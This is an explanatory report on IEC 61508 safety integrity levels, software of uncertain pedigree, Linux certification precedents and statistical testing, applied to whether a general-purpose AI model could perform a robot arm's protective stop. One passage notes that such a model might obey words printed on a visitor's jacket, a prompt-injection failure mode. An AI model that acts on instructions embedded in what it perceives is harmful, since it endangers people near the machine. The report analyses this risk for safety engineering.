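# Can general-purpose AI models be certified for safety-critical use?

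## What does it mean to certify something to a safety integrity level?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. For example, a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before its windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation around the windings protects against the same danger, but it is not functional safety because it does not detect or respond to anything. Both examples come from the International Electrotechnical Commission's introductory guide (IEC, 2004) to IEC 61508, the general international standard on functional safety for electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Standards bodies have adapted IEC 61508 for cars, railways, process plants and machinery. Certifying a protection system under IEC 61508 means showing, with evidence that an independent party can check, that the system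 does its protective job at one of four grades of dependability, called safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4).

A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which reads and writes text. A general-purpose model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until its outputs fit the data, rather than from a written list of rules. The same model may draft a letter, describe a photograph, write a program or choose a robot's next movement, and its developer has no specification for any one of these uses. Functional-safety engineers, by contrast, start with one danger in one place and specify one action against it.

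### Hazards, safety functions and demands

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a set of guidelines for machine control systems, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A safety function is an action that brings the system to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one specified hazard. A demand is an event that triggers a safety function.

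The IEC guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which someone has to lift to clean the blade. A hazard analysis might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 millimetres, and that the blade must stop within one second. Those two figures describe the safety function. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function has to be, based on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it, and whether operators lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The finished requirement states that when the cover rises by 5 millimetres or more, the motor loses power and the brake stops the blade within one second, and that this function shall have SIL 2. Engineers must specify both the function and its SIL before they design the system.

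IEC treats functional safety as only one way of dealing with a hazard. The first choice is to design the hazard out of the machine, and a safety function deals with any hazard that remains.

### The four levels

IEC 61508 has two scales for the same four levels because some safety functions rarely have to act, while others act constantly. In low-demand operation, where demands come no more than once a year, the scale is the average probability that the function fails when a demand arrives. For functions that face more frequent demands or work continuously, the scale is the average number of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it stops the safety function from acting when it should, whereas halting a machine for no reason is a safe failure.

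Lundteigen and Rausand teach the bands below in *Concepts and Requirements* at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The last column converts the hourly rates into years of round-the-clock operation.

| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Average years between dangerous failures, at the hourly rate |
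|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it. Safety functions that are rarely needed and those that are needed often are measured on different scales because their failures lead to accidents in different ways. An emergency valve that has to close once in a decade can sit broken for years without hurting anyone. Harm can occur only if the valve is broken when it is needed, so the useful measure is the probability of failure per demand. If a function is needed every few minutes, a dangerous failure leads to a dangerous event almost at once. The rates of the two are then close to each other, so dangerous failures per hour is a better measure.

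According to Lundteigen and Rausand, process plants commonly require SIL 1 or SIL 2 for shutdown functions, SIL 3 applies to last lines of defence such as the isolation of an oil well, and SIL 4 is common for critical functions in railway signalling. The machinery guidelines stop at SIL 3. No single system may be credited with a failure rate below the bottom of the SIL 4 band. According to a note in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft third edition of the standard's first part, these limits are the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. Such low rates are also hard to confirm by testing alone.

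IEC does not prescribe a level for any particular function, nor a method for choosing one. One method is plain arithmetic, which Lüth (2025), in *Legal Requirements*, a lecture at the University of Bremen, sets out as follows. Let A be the tolerable risk of death per year, C the number of times per year that the unprotected process goes wrong, and B the share of those events that kill someone. The safety function may then fail with a probability E of at most

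E ≤ A / (B × C).

Lüth applies this to a chemical plant where the process goes wrong once in five years and one such event in a hundred is fatal. Without protection, the risk of a death is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 per year, or one in 500 years. If the tolerable risk is one in a million per year, E must not exceed 0.0005. Demands come less than once a year, so the low-demand scale applies and the required level is SIL 3.

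The result is very sensitive to A. Lüth's lecture lists one in a million as broadly acceptable for anybody and one in ten thousand as the maximum for employees. With the employee figure, the same plant's safety function is allowed to fail on one demand in twenty, which is SIL 1, two levels lower than with one in a million. The required level therefore depends on a judgement about whom the plant endangers and how much danger they should accept. Other methods don't use probabilities. With a risk graph, common in machinery, the engineer determines a grade by answering three questions: how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way.

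### A robot arm near people

For example, a factory robot arm might move parts at a bench where people also work. The hazard is that the arm strikes someone, and the safety function is to stop the arm before contact. A demand occurs whenever a person comes too close, perhaps several times an hour, so this is high-demand operation.

Suppose that the arm runs day and night and that one dangerous failure in 200 years is tolerable. Two hundred years is 1,752,000 hours, so the tolerable rate is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which falls in the SIL 2 band. If the arm instead works one shift of 2,000 hours a year, it runs for only 400,000 hours in 200 years, and the tolerable rate rises to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is SIL 1. A company with a thousand arms running day and night, each failing at exactly 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, should expect about five dangerous failures a year.

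Robot builders seldom need to start with such a calculation, because the standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2:2025, sets default levels. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, the default is SIL 2 or its machinery equivalent for a protective stop, the kind in this example, and SIL 1 for an emergency stop. A designer may choose a different level after a more comprehensive risk assessment, but this requires more documentation.

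A general-purpose model could have any of three roles here:

- It performs the stop function. The model watches the camera images, judges that a person is too close and commands the stop.
- It drives the arm, for instance by turning a spoken instruction into movements, while another system stops the arm when someone approaches.
- It helps engineers to write the software of the stop system, and never runs in the robot at all.

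The SIL 2 requirement applies directly to the model only if the model performs the stop. A model that drives the arm can stay outside the requirement, but not automatically. The IEC guide explains that, under IEC 61508, a control system counts as safety-related if it carries out a safety function. If one system carries out several safety functions that are not sufficiently independent of each other, the strictest level among them applies to the whole system. Independence is also a concern if the driving model shares a computer with the stop logic and could delay or corrupt it. A model that helps write the software can cause harm only through uncaught errors it leaves in the code.

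### Random and systematic failures

The standard sorts every failure of a safety-related system into one of two kinds. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes and comments on the definitions in the current (2010) edition. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation and occurs at a random time, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a brake lining wears through. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a large population of relays fails at a steady rate that engineers can estimate with reasonable accuracy.

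A systematic failure has a fixed cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documents can remove. For example, the specification for the robot arm may have overlooked that a person could crouch under the bench, or a programmer may have compared a distance in metres with a limit in millimetres. Replacing a worn part ends a random failure, but an identical replacement controller will have the same systematic fault, as will every other arm of the same design. The failure recurs whenever the triggering conditions return, so engineers can provoke it deliberately by recreating them.

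All software failures are systematic, because software does not wear out. This includes failures of AI models that choose their outputs partly by chance. Given the same image, such a model might command a stop on one run and miss the person on the next. This behaviour fits poorly with the standard's definition of a systematic failure as one related to its cause "in a deterministic way". However, the only other category is random hardware failure, which results from hardware degradation, and no hardware has degraded here. Ladkin also warns that "random" in the standard does not have its statistical meaning.

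### Grading the way people build software

Engineers can calculate a failure rate for the brake of the robot arm from data on similar brakes, but they have no comparable data for the software. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, a reprint of IEC's answers to common questions, explains that statistical methods describe failure rates from wear well, but experts do not widely accept that these methods apply to systematic behaviour. In general, engineers can therefore show numerically that a system meets its SIL target only for random hardware failures. For software, assessors have to judge the quality of the precautions against failure instead.

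The standard turns that judgement into a grade from 1 to 4, called systematic capability. The grade reflects how well a component's development guards against systematic failures, and so gives the highest SIL for which the component is suitable. It depends on the methods the developers used. The options listed by Lundteigen and Rausand include formal or semi-formal specification, modular design, built-in fault detection, a careful choice of programming language and compiler, and several kinds of testing. Lüth also lists discouraged practices, including recursion, dynamic memory and unrestricted pointers, which make a program's behaviour harder to predict. The demands rise with the level. In Lüth's summary, SIL 1 requires basic quality assurance, SIL 2 requires safety-directed quality assurance and more tests, SIL 3 requires exhaustive testing and possibly formal methods (mathematical proof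 that a program meets its specification), and SIL 4 requires formal methods and the state of the art throughout.

A figure such as 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour is an estimate for the brake but a convention for the software. If competent people used the methods prescribed for SIL 2, everyone agrees to treat the software as good enough for SIL 2. IEC acknowledges in the 2025 draft that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but allows developers who have met all the requirements to claim that they have achieved the target. Without this convention, the standard would do little about programming errors or mistakes in a specification, which, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out, a bare reliability target does not cover. The requirements rest on industry experience and judgement, but that experience comes mostly from programs that people wrote line by line to a specification,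 so it is no evidence about weights that a training run produced.

Until recently, according to Lüth, developers could not leave a known bug in safety-related software and argue that it would rarely matter. But neural networks, such as those that recognise traffic signs, perform correctly only with a certain probability, and automotive standards committees have begun to adapt their standards to this. Lüth worries that manufacturers will use the same probabilistic argument to excuse ordinary bugs that they ought to fix.

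Duplication helps less with software than with hardware. Microchip's *Rationale*, documentation from a chip maker, describes the permitted gain: two sufficiently independent elements, each of systematic capability N, can count together as N + 1, and designers may use this step only once. The difficulty is independence. Lüth gives the probability that both of two channels fail as

P(both) = P(common cause) + P(first) × P(second).

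If two channels each fail on one demand in a thousand and are fully independent, both fail together on one demand in a million. If a shared fault also disables both on one demand in ten thousand, they fail together on about 101 demands in a million, and the shared fault causes about 100 of those failures. Two copies of the same program share every fault in it. Having separate teams write different programs for the two channels helps, but both teams still work from the same specification.

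### What an assessor examines

The IEC writes the standard but does not issue certificates. Independent bodies do that, such as the TÜV inspection organisations in Germany. According to Lüth, a certificate can cover either a company's general ability to develop products that conform to the standard or the conformity of one specific product. Companies may certify themselves, but an outside body usually does it. The assessor must be more independent of the developers at higher levels, coming from a separate department at SIL 3 and a separate organisation at SIL 4.

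Much of the assessment consists of tracing records. For the robot arm's stop function, the assessor starts with the hazard analysis and the requirement it produced, for example that the arm must be at rest before a person can reach it. The assessor then checks which part of the design implements the requirement, which code implements that part, and which tests exercised the code. The draft software part, IEC (2025), follows the same order: a safety requirements specification, a validation plan, architecture, detailed design, code, tests of single modules, tests of the integrated software, and validation of the whole. It also covers support tools such as compilers, and later modifications, since a small change can invalidate an earlier proof. For hardware, the assessor checks the failure-rate calculations and the amount of redundancy. The assessor can also examine the competence of the people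 involved.

Such an examination results in what Lundteigen and Rausand call the claimed SIL, the level that analysis and testing support before the system is installed. They distinguish it from the required SIL, which comes from the risk assessment, and the achieved SIL, which operators can establish only from failure reports once the system is in use. A certificate issued before installation therefore can't confirm the achieved SIL.

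### A level belongs to a whole safety function

Suppliers advertise SIL 2 sensors and SIL 3 controllers. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, also reprinted from IEC, explains that "SIL 2 sensor" means a sensor capable of supporting safety functions up to SIL 2, and that a SIL is not a property of the component itself. The scope of IEC's draft third edition now states that developers may apply the standard to a component or a tool, but that only a complete safety function can receive a final SIL. The latest vote on the draft closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, and the 2010 edition remains current until the new one is published.

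A safety function can fall short of SIL 2 even when each of its parts is within the SIL 2 band. The stop function of the robot arm needs a scanner to detect the person, a controller to decide and a brake to halt the arm. Suppose that each has a dangerous failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, well inside the SIL 2 band. A dangerous failure in any one of them defeats the function, so the rates add up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the function as a whole reaches only SIL 1. Better parts would not guarantee a safe system either, because an installer may mount the scanner where it does not cover the floor beside the bench. Omron gives incorrect installation as a simple example of how suitable parts can still make an unsuitable system. Software can also limit the result. If the hardware meets SIL 2 but the software has a systematic capability of only 1, the function is limited to SIL 1.

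A general-purpose model therefore could not be certified as "SIL 2" on its own. At most, a developer could claim that the model has systematic capability 2 for a stated function under stated conditions, and the robot's builder would still have to make the case for the complete stop function. A model that helps write the code would not receive a SIL either. IEC has separate requirements for how much confidence engineers may place in a support tool.

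### Counterparts in other sectors

Other industries grade dependability in their own ways. "Integrity level" in the loose sense covers all of the schemes below.

| Sector and standard | Grades, least to most demanding | What decides the grade |
|---|---|---|
| General industry, IEC 61508 | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | How much a safety function has to reduce the risk |
| Machinery, ISO 13849-1 | Performance level (PL) a, b, c, d, e | Severity of injury, frequency of exposure, chance of avoiding harm |
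| Cars, ISO 26262 | Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A, B, C, D | Severity, exposure, and whether the driver or others could control the situation |
| Aviation software, DO-178C | Design assurance level E, D, C, B, A | How badly a failure would affect the aircraft and the people aboard |
| Medical device software, IEC 62304 | Class A, B, C | The worst injury to which the software could contribute |

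These grades are not interchangeable. Level A is the strictest in aviation but the mildest in cars and medical devices. The machinery scale is closest to the SILs because both attach a rate of dangerous failures per hour to a safety function, so ISO 10218-2 accepts either PL d or SIL 2 for a robot's protective stop. The automotive grade takes into account whether a driver could still brake or steer to avoid harm, but a worker with their back to a robot arm has no equivalent way to avoid it. Aviation levels and medical classes determine how rigorous the development must be, without attaching a failure rate to the software. A supplier who moves a controller from cars to robots can reuse much of the evidence, but has to justify the level again for the hazards of the arm and the conditions of the factory.

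## How do the standards admit software whose history is unknown?

Safety engineers dealt with ready-made software, such as operating systems, compilers and databases, long before anyone considered putting a general-purpose model into a robot. Such software saves years of work, but its makers seldom kept the records that an assessor under IEC 61508 needs. Engineers call it software of uncertain pedigree, or SOUP, though some people read the acronym as "unknown pedigree" or "unknown provenance". The term goes back to two reports that the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 2001. One covers the evidence realistically obtainable about an existing component, and the other covers how to use that evidence under IEC 61508. HSE offered the reports as an illustration of a principled approach, not necessarily as its own policy.

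### What the HSE reports proposed

Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, in *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, a short introduction to this work, did not treat SOUP as bad software. They expected a small, stable program with many users to become very reliable, because users report faults and developers correct them. They supported this with a worst-case bound on the mean time to failure (MTTF) after a usage time t:

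MTTF ≥ (e × t) / (N × d)

Here e is 2.718, N is the number of faults at release, and d is the number of times a fault makes the software fail before the developers fix it. A program with ten initial faults, each fixed after its first failure, should therefore run for at least 272 years between failures after 1,000 years of use. If an upgrade adds five new faults and has only ten years of use, the bound falls to at most 5.4 years, so a product that keeps gaining functions may never become more reliable.

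Even reliable SOUP is difficult to justify, because buyers usually get a black box with few design documents and many functions they don't need. Bishop and colleagues therefore wanted engineers to deal with SOUP when they choose a system's architecture. For each candidate design, engineers list the SOUP component's dangerous failures and look for ways to limit the effects. They can isolate the component, put it in a "wrapper" that blocks unwanted features and checks results, or add an external interlock. Otherwise they need evidence that the component fails rarely enough. They collect tests, analyses and field experience in an "evidence profile", which becomes part of the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Higher integrity levels need more rigorous evidence, and source code analysis may then be essential.

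One worked example is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises factories on handling explosive dusts, with safety claims at SIL 2. It ran on Microsoft Windows, and its developers used a commercial Prolog system and Microsoft's C++ compiler. If Windows failed, it would crash or freeze, and the user would notice. Nobody had to show that Windows was free of faults. Faulty code from the Prolog system could give wrong advice unnoticed, so the developers checked for it with static analysis, acceptance tests and statistical tests. They wrote the part that calculated the advice to a formal specification under a SIL 2 process, so that part was not SOUP.

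### Three routes in IEC 61508

The software part of the standard, IEC 61508-3, has three routes for an existing component that will perform all or part of a safety function. CASS (2023), a guide for assessors, lists the evidence for each route.

Route 1S, compliant development, applies when the component's developers followed IEC 61508 at the appropriate level, so the assessor can inspect the usual records. If the component already has a certificate, the assessor checks that the certificate covers the exact version and applies to the new system's hardware and build tools. This route makes well-documented software easier to reuse, but it can't be used for software of unknown history.

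Route 2S is proven in use, a claim that documented operating experience shows a component to be dependable enough. The supplier needs auditable records of how many copies are running, a database of reported faults, and figures showing that the fault density is declining. Bulk sales of untraceable licences do not count, because there is no evidence that anyone used them. The supplier must also compare the resulting failure estimate statistically with the figures for the SIL. A 2016 IEC specification limits such claims for software to SIL 1 and SIL 2. The developers must document every combination of input data, execution sequence and timing that the claim covers, and show that each occurred in the earlier use with the same relative frequency. The hardware must also be identical. IEC notes that hidden internal states can make the software behave differently even when all of these are the same.

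Route 3S is the assessment of non-compliant development. CASS describes it as the route for components without enough operating hours for a proven-in-use claim. The assessor expects:

- a full specification of what the component must do in its new application, as rigorous as for any safety component of the same systematic capability
- a design specification precise enough to show that the component meets those requirements
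- documented tests and reviews of all parts of the code
- evidence that functions the application does not need cannot interfere with safety, because engineers have removed, disabled, isolated or extensively tested them
- an account of all credible failure mechanisms and the measures against them
- a complete definition of the configuration and of the hardware and software environment

Route 3S therefore allows software whose development history is missing, but only if someone now knows the product as well as they would have known a purpose-built one. Suppliers may combine routes, for instance by using 2S for an old release with a long record, 3S for the changes since then, and 1S for all later work. Each existing component also needs a safety manual for the engineers who build it into a system, covering how to use it, the assumptions that use depends on, and any known problems.

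### Medical, automotive and aviation rules

The medical software standard, IEC 62304, defines SOUP more broadly than the HSE reports do, including any generally available software that was not developed for use in a medical device, even if its development records are good. Manufacturers must identify each such item and its version. Depending on the safety class, they must also specify what it has to do, describe the hardware and software it needs, and evaluate whether its published faults could contribute to a hazard. They do not have to reconstruct its design, so the burden is lighter than under route 3S.

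For cars, clause 12 of ISO 26262-8 lets a manufacturer qualify an existing software component by specifying it and showing that it meets the specification and suits the intended use. ISO/PAS 8926 (2024) covers pre-existing software in more detail, and according to the software company Codethink it shares the principles of route 3S. In aviation, DO-178C treats service history as an alternative method for which an applicant may receive some credit. The authority considers how long the software has been in service, how similar the earlier environment was to the new one, how well operators reported problems, and how much the software has changed.

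### Linux as a precedent

Linux is the closest precedent for admitting large general-purpose software. Thousands of people have built this operating system without a safety application in mind, and its core, the kernel, never had a formal specification. In *Safety Linux vs Safe(ty) Linux*, Ahmann and Albertella (2025) name route 3S and clause 12 of ISO 26262-8 as the routes to certifying Linux.

People have pursued safety certification for Linux for more than two decades. According to OSADL, an industry association for open source software in automation, early reports from HSE found Linux potentially suitable for SIL 1 or SIL 2, and for SIL 3 with great effort. In 2012 OSADL started a project called SIL2LinuxMP to assemble the data needed for a SIL 2 certification. In *SIL2LinuxMP*, the project's safety coordinator, Mc Guire, judged that Linux at the automotive level ASIL B was "doable".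 *ELISA to Certify Safety Critical Linux-bases Systems Including Automotive Grade Linux* (2019), an article on the launch of ELISA, a successor project at the Linux Foundation, quotes OSADL as later crediting SIL2LinuxMP with "some groundwork". ELISA still called the task "a challenging activity" when it introduced a seminar on eight years of lessons.

Codethink has since developed CTRL OS, a Linux-based operating system, and had the certification body exida assess it against IEC 61508. *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment* (Moore, 2025) concludes that Codethink's process, as applied to CTRL OS, meets the relevant requirements at SIL 3. The assessment covers CTRL OS's ability to schedule critical processes in real time, detect when one exceeds its time budget or misses a deadline, and terminate a process. A watchdog timer monitors the scheduler and forces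 a reaction if an expected signal fails to arrive. Applications must respect assumptions of use, and only competent parties may integrate the system.

This assessment covered a process and did not certify a product. exida worked mainly from a snapshot of the documentation, left hardware out of scope and did not assess specific test results. Moore names a final safety case assessment as the next step, and Codethink was still completing it in 2026. exida nevertheless announced in its press release, *Codethink Announces World’s First Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-Based OS* (2025), that it had validated the safety argument for using CTRL OS in systems up to SIL 3 or ASIL D.

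Ladkin (2025) objected in a mailing-list post, *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, that the claim has no clear meaning, because systematic capability derives from the SIL of a particular safety function and a generic operating system is not attached to one. In a second message, Ladkin added that anyone who uses CTRL OS in a safety function must show an assessor more than 50 kinds of document required by IEC 61508-3, many of which Codethink probably lacks. Route 3S partly answers the second objection, since it allows the supplier to assemble evidence afterwards. The first objection is harder to answer, and it applies even more to a general-purpose model, because CTRL OS at least has four defined features.

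Red Hat, a large Linux distributor, announced in May 2025 that exida had certified its In-Vehicle Operating System to ASIL B as a "safety element out of context", meaning a component that the supplier develops without knowing the vehicle it will go into. The supplier writes down assumptions of use, and the carmaker has to make sure that the vehicle satisfies them. In 2024, exida had certified a single mathematics library as a first step (exida, *Red Hat Achieves Major Milestone for In-Vehicle Linux w/ Functional Safety Certification*, 2024).

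The certificate covers only the parts of Linux that Red Hat lists: selected parts of the kernel, such as memory management, process scheduling and file systems, along with a few system services and a subset of the standard C library. The first hardware it covers is the Renesas R-Car S4 chip. Customers must use Red Hat's signed packages instead of building the system from source, compile safety-critical programs with a qualified toolchain, and restrict those programs to the certified functions. Within these limits, safety-critical programs up to ASIL B may share a kernel with ordinary ones.

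Red Hat also had to find a specification. *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (2025), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, reports that the company extracted requirements from the Linux manual pages and wrote tests for each one. Tracing the requirements to the code still appeared unfinished.

Elektrobit, an automotive software supplier, has a weaker result for its EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications. Flaherty reports in *Functional safety assessment for open source automotive Linux* that TÜV Nord gave it a positive technical assessment against ASIL B and SIL 2, again as an element out of context. A footnote in Elektrobit's *EB corbos Linux for automotive* calls this a "feasibility report". TÜV SÜD did issue an ASIL B certificate, but for the base of Elektrobit's hypervisor, which runs beneath Linux. According to Automotive World, the hypervisor hosts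 the monitors that the product's safety depends on, and full certification of the Linux product was still to come.

### A general-purpose model on routes 1S and 3S

In the robot example, suppose that a general-purpose model watches the camera images and performs the stop function at SIL 2.

Existing models cannot use Route 1S, because their developers did not follow IEC 61508. A company with enough money could train a new one under a safety plan, with controlled data, reviewed training code and independent tests. But the assessor would also check the design against CASS's rules. The safety-related part should be as small and simple as practicable, the design should be modular and comprehensible, and all of the software counts as safety-related unless the safety functions are adequately independent of the rest. Billions of weights that jointly produce every answer do not meet these rules.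 Developers who started from the specification of a stop function would also train a small detector of people, because they would have little reason to build a model that can draft letters.

That leaves route 3S, which starts with a specification for the new application that the robot's builder can write without the model's developer. Image size, lighting and response time are easy to state, but nobody can define in pixels which images contain a person. The specification has to describe scenes instead, such as a person standing, crouching or lying within two metres of the arm. Such a requirement can be tested but is never complete, since someone may walk in behind a sheet of plywood that hides everything except their feet. Spending more money can add scenes to the list but can't prove that none are missing. Small, specialised detectors have the same problem.

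The developer knows the model's architecture, how the training ran and much about the data, and a contract could oblige the company to show all this to an assessor. These design records explain how the weights came about, but not why they will produce a stop when someone crouches under the bench. In a conventional program, the assessor can trace that requirement to the lines that compare a distance with a limit. Researchers can link some parts of a neural network to particular concepts, but they have no established method for turning a large model into a design description that predicts its response to a new image. Better access would not give the assessor such a description, because the developer does not have one either.

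Verification has to treat the software that runs the model separately from the weights. This software loads the weights and does the arithmetic, and engineers can review and test it like any other code if someone pays for the work. They cannot review the weights by reading them, and the usual measures of test coverage do not help either. In an ordinary program, engineers can count which lines the tests have executed, and an unexecuted line is a warning. In many networks, a single image involves practically every weight, so complete coverage is trivial to achieve and does not show that the model works correctly. The remaining option is to test the model on a very large number of images, and whether this can support a SIL 2 claim is a statistical question.

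Unneeded functions are a bigger obstacle. Red Hat excludes unnecessary kernel code from its product, then tries to make the rest interfere with safety functions. Its engineers send the kernel malformed calls from the non-safety side, measure delays under heavy load, and keep an external ASIL B watchdog as a last safeguard. Engineers cannot delete a general-purpose model's ability to read text in this way, because that ability has no separate file or block of weights. A wrapper can reject every output except "stop" and "continue", but it does not prevent the other abilities from influencing the choice between them. For example, a model that follows written instructions might respond to words printed on a visitor's jacket. Engineers could remove much of the surplus by training a smaller model to copy only the person detection, but this would be a new, specialised component that needs its own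 evidence. Specialists dispute whether generality should rule out certification altogether, but under route 3S it at least creates a burden of proof that the supplier has no good way to meet.

Engineers can handle some of the credible failure mechanisms. A watchdog can stop the arm when an answer is late or missing, and a wrapper can stop it when an answer is malformed. Neither can catch a wrong "continue", because it looks exactly like a correct one. To catch that error, the builder needs another way to detect people, such as a laser scanner, and the scanner, rather than the model, then provides the protection.

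Change control is easier until the first update. A builder that obtains the weights can freeze them, record a checksum and run them on fixed hardware. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the builder needs a contract that forbids unannounced changes. When the Linux scheduler is corrected, engineers can see which lines have changed and work out which tests to repeat. But retraining a model may alter every weight slightly, and an update that improves its performance with people in dark clothing could worsen it with people on ladders. A builder with enough money can repeat the whole test campaign after each update, but engineers have no reliable way to limit it to the affected parts.

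The developer and the builder could together write much of the safety manual. They could state the permitted cameras, lighting, hardware, software version and response time, and what the robot should do if the model stops responding. They could list measured weaknesses in place of known bugs. But CASS requires adequate justification for every claim in the manual, so the strength of a claim that the model detects people under those conditions would depend on the design and verification evidence for it.

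### How far the Linux comparison holds

Linux and general-purpose models are both large, change often and had no safety specification at the start. Codethink points out that open source licences typically disclaim fitness for any particular purpose and leave that judgement to the integrator. Red Hat's certificate shows that an assessor will accept a specification written after the software and a tailored reading of the standard. A model developer could reasonably ask for the same flexibility.

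The Linux assessments were possible because the kernel has a bounded interface and readable source code. Shape of Code estimates very roughly that the kernel has 2,000 functions with 10,000 optional behaviours, which would need about 24,000 test files, one positive and one negative for each, before counting combinations. That is a lot of work, but a company can plan and finish it. Linux, like a model, has an enormous number of possible inputs, since a program can ask the kernel to write any data to a file. But the kernel copies the data without regard to its meaning, so testing it with one text is good evidence of how it will handle another. Testing a model with one picture is much weaker evidence about the next, because its answer depends on the content of the image.

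Reviewers can read the source code to confirm that the kernel treats all data alike and to see which parts a safety function uses. Few people, if any, have read all of Linux that closely, and Red Hat also relies heavily on tests and isolation. Still, an engineer who doubts a particular function can read its code to check it. Anyone can download and run a model whose weights are published, but having the weights doesn't let an engineer check the model in this way.

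The guarantees that exida examined in CTRL OS were also much simpler than the one the robot needs. An independent clock can check whether a process meets its deadline, but not whether the model has overlooked someone under the bench.

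## Can testing or experience in use show that a model fails rarely enough?

An assessor cannot tell from a general-purpose model's weights whether it will stop the robot arm when someone crouches under the bench, but engineers can run the model many times and count its failures. This works even though all software failures are systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that a program may fail every time it receives a certain input, but such inputs arrive partly by chance, so the failures also occur partly by chance.

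### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a safety function fails on each demand with the same unknown probability p, and that one demand has no influence on the next. The function then gets through n demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below some limit, the tester chooses n so that a system exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

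(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. For 99% confidence it is about 4.6/p. The table gives the resulting n for the upper edge of each SIL band for low-demand operation, alongside the figures in IEC's guidance.

| Level | Limit on p | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence | IEC 61508-7, Annex D, 95% confidence |
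|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 300,000 |

The 95% means that a system whose failure rate is at the limit would pass the test by luck at most one time in twenty. The probability that the system is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

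A system that only just meets its target will usually fail such a test. A system whose true failure probability is half the limit passes 22% of the time, and one at a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time. The claim can still be supported after one failure, but for a limit of 0.01 the number of demands required rises from 299 to 473. An assessor may not accept the longer test, because the failure has revealed a fault that someone ought to fix, and the fixed version has no record yet.

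For functions that are used often or continuously, testing is measured in hours rather than demands. At a constant failure rate λ, the chance of no failure in a time t is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than λ therefore takes a time of about 3/λ without a failure. The robot arm from the earlier example is allowed one dangerous failure per 200 years of continuous operation, so it needs 600 robot-years without a dangerous failure, or 1,000 robots running for about seven months. If one dangerous failure occurs during that time, the total needed rises to about 950 robot-years.

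### The figures in Annex D

The figures in the last column come from part 7 of the standard, which IEC (2000) describes as initial guidelines for people competent in statistical analysis. They are calculated with the same formula, but with p set at the strict end of each band. For SIL 1, p is 0.01, although the band extends to 0.1. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, use the lax end and get 30 demands for SIL 1. For the robot arm, the strict end of SIL 2 means 30 million hours, or about 3,400 robot-years instead of 600.

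IEC does not explain the choice. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, from the engineering blog of the chip maker Analog Devices, suggests two explanations. The table may be conservative, or it may assume that the component is only one part of the safety function and may account for only a tenth of the permitted failures. The second explanation makes sense for a model used to decide when to stop, since the camera and the brake can fail too. The table for car makers, in ISO 26262, requires only 70% confidence, which reduces the 30 million hours to 12 million for the same failure rate.

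Annex D also requires more than 100 test cases to use its simple formula, so the 29 demands for the least strict end of SIL 1 would be too few.

In a 2016 talk, also titled *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin complained that the annex had not changed since 1997 and mixed up two statistical models, and called its recommendation of the method for operating systems "woefully misleading". A German working group set out to supply better material. IEC lists a revised Annex D, with new wording, explanations and examples, among the significant changes in the third edition of part 7. The 2025 draft of part 6 also has a new annex on estimating failure rates from field reports, which includes confidence intervals and the assumptions behind the data collection. A revised table could target a different point in each band, but the 3/p rule would still hold because it follows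 from probability theory.

### Where testing runs out

Statistical testing has worked for some critical software. Engineers tested the final version of the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that it would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Ladkin considers the statistics suitable for this kind of function, an emergency reactor shutdown that has to work 999 times out of 1,000.

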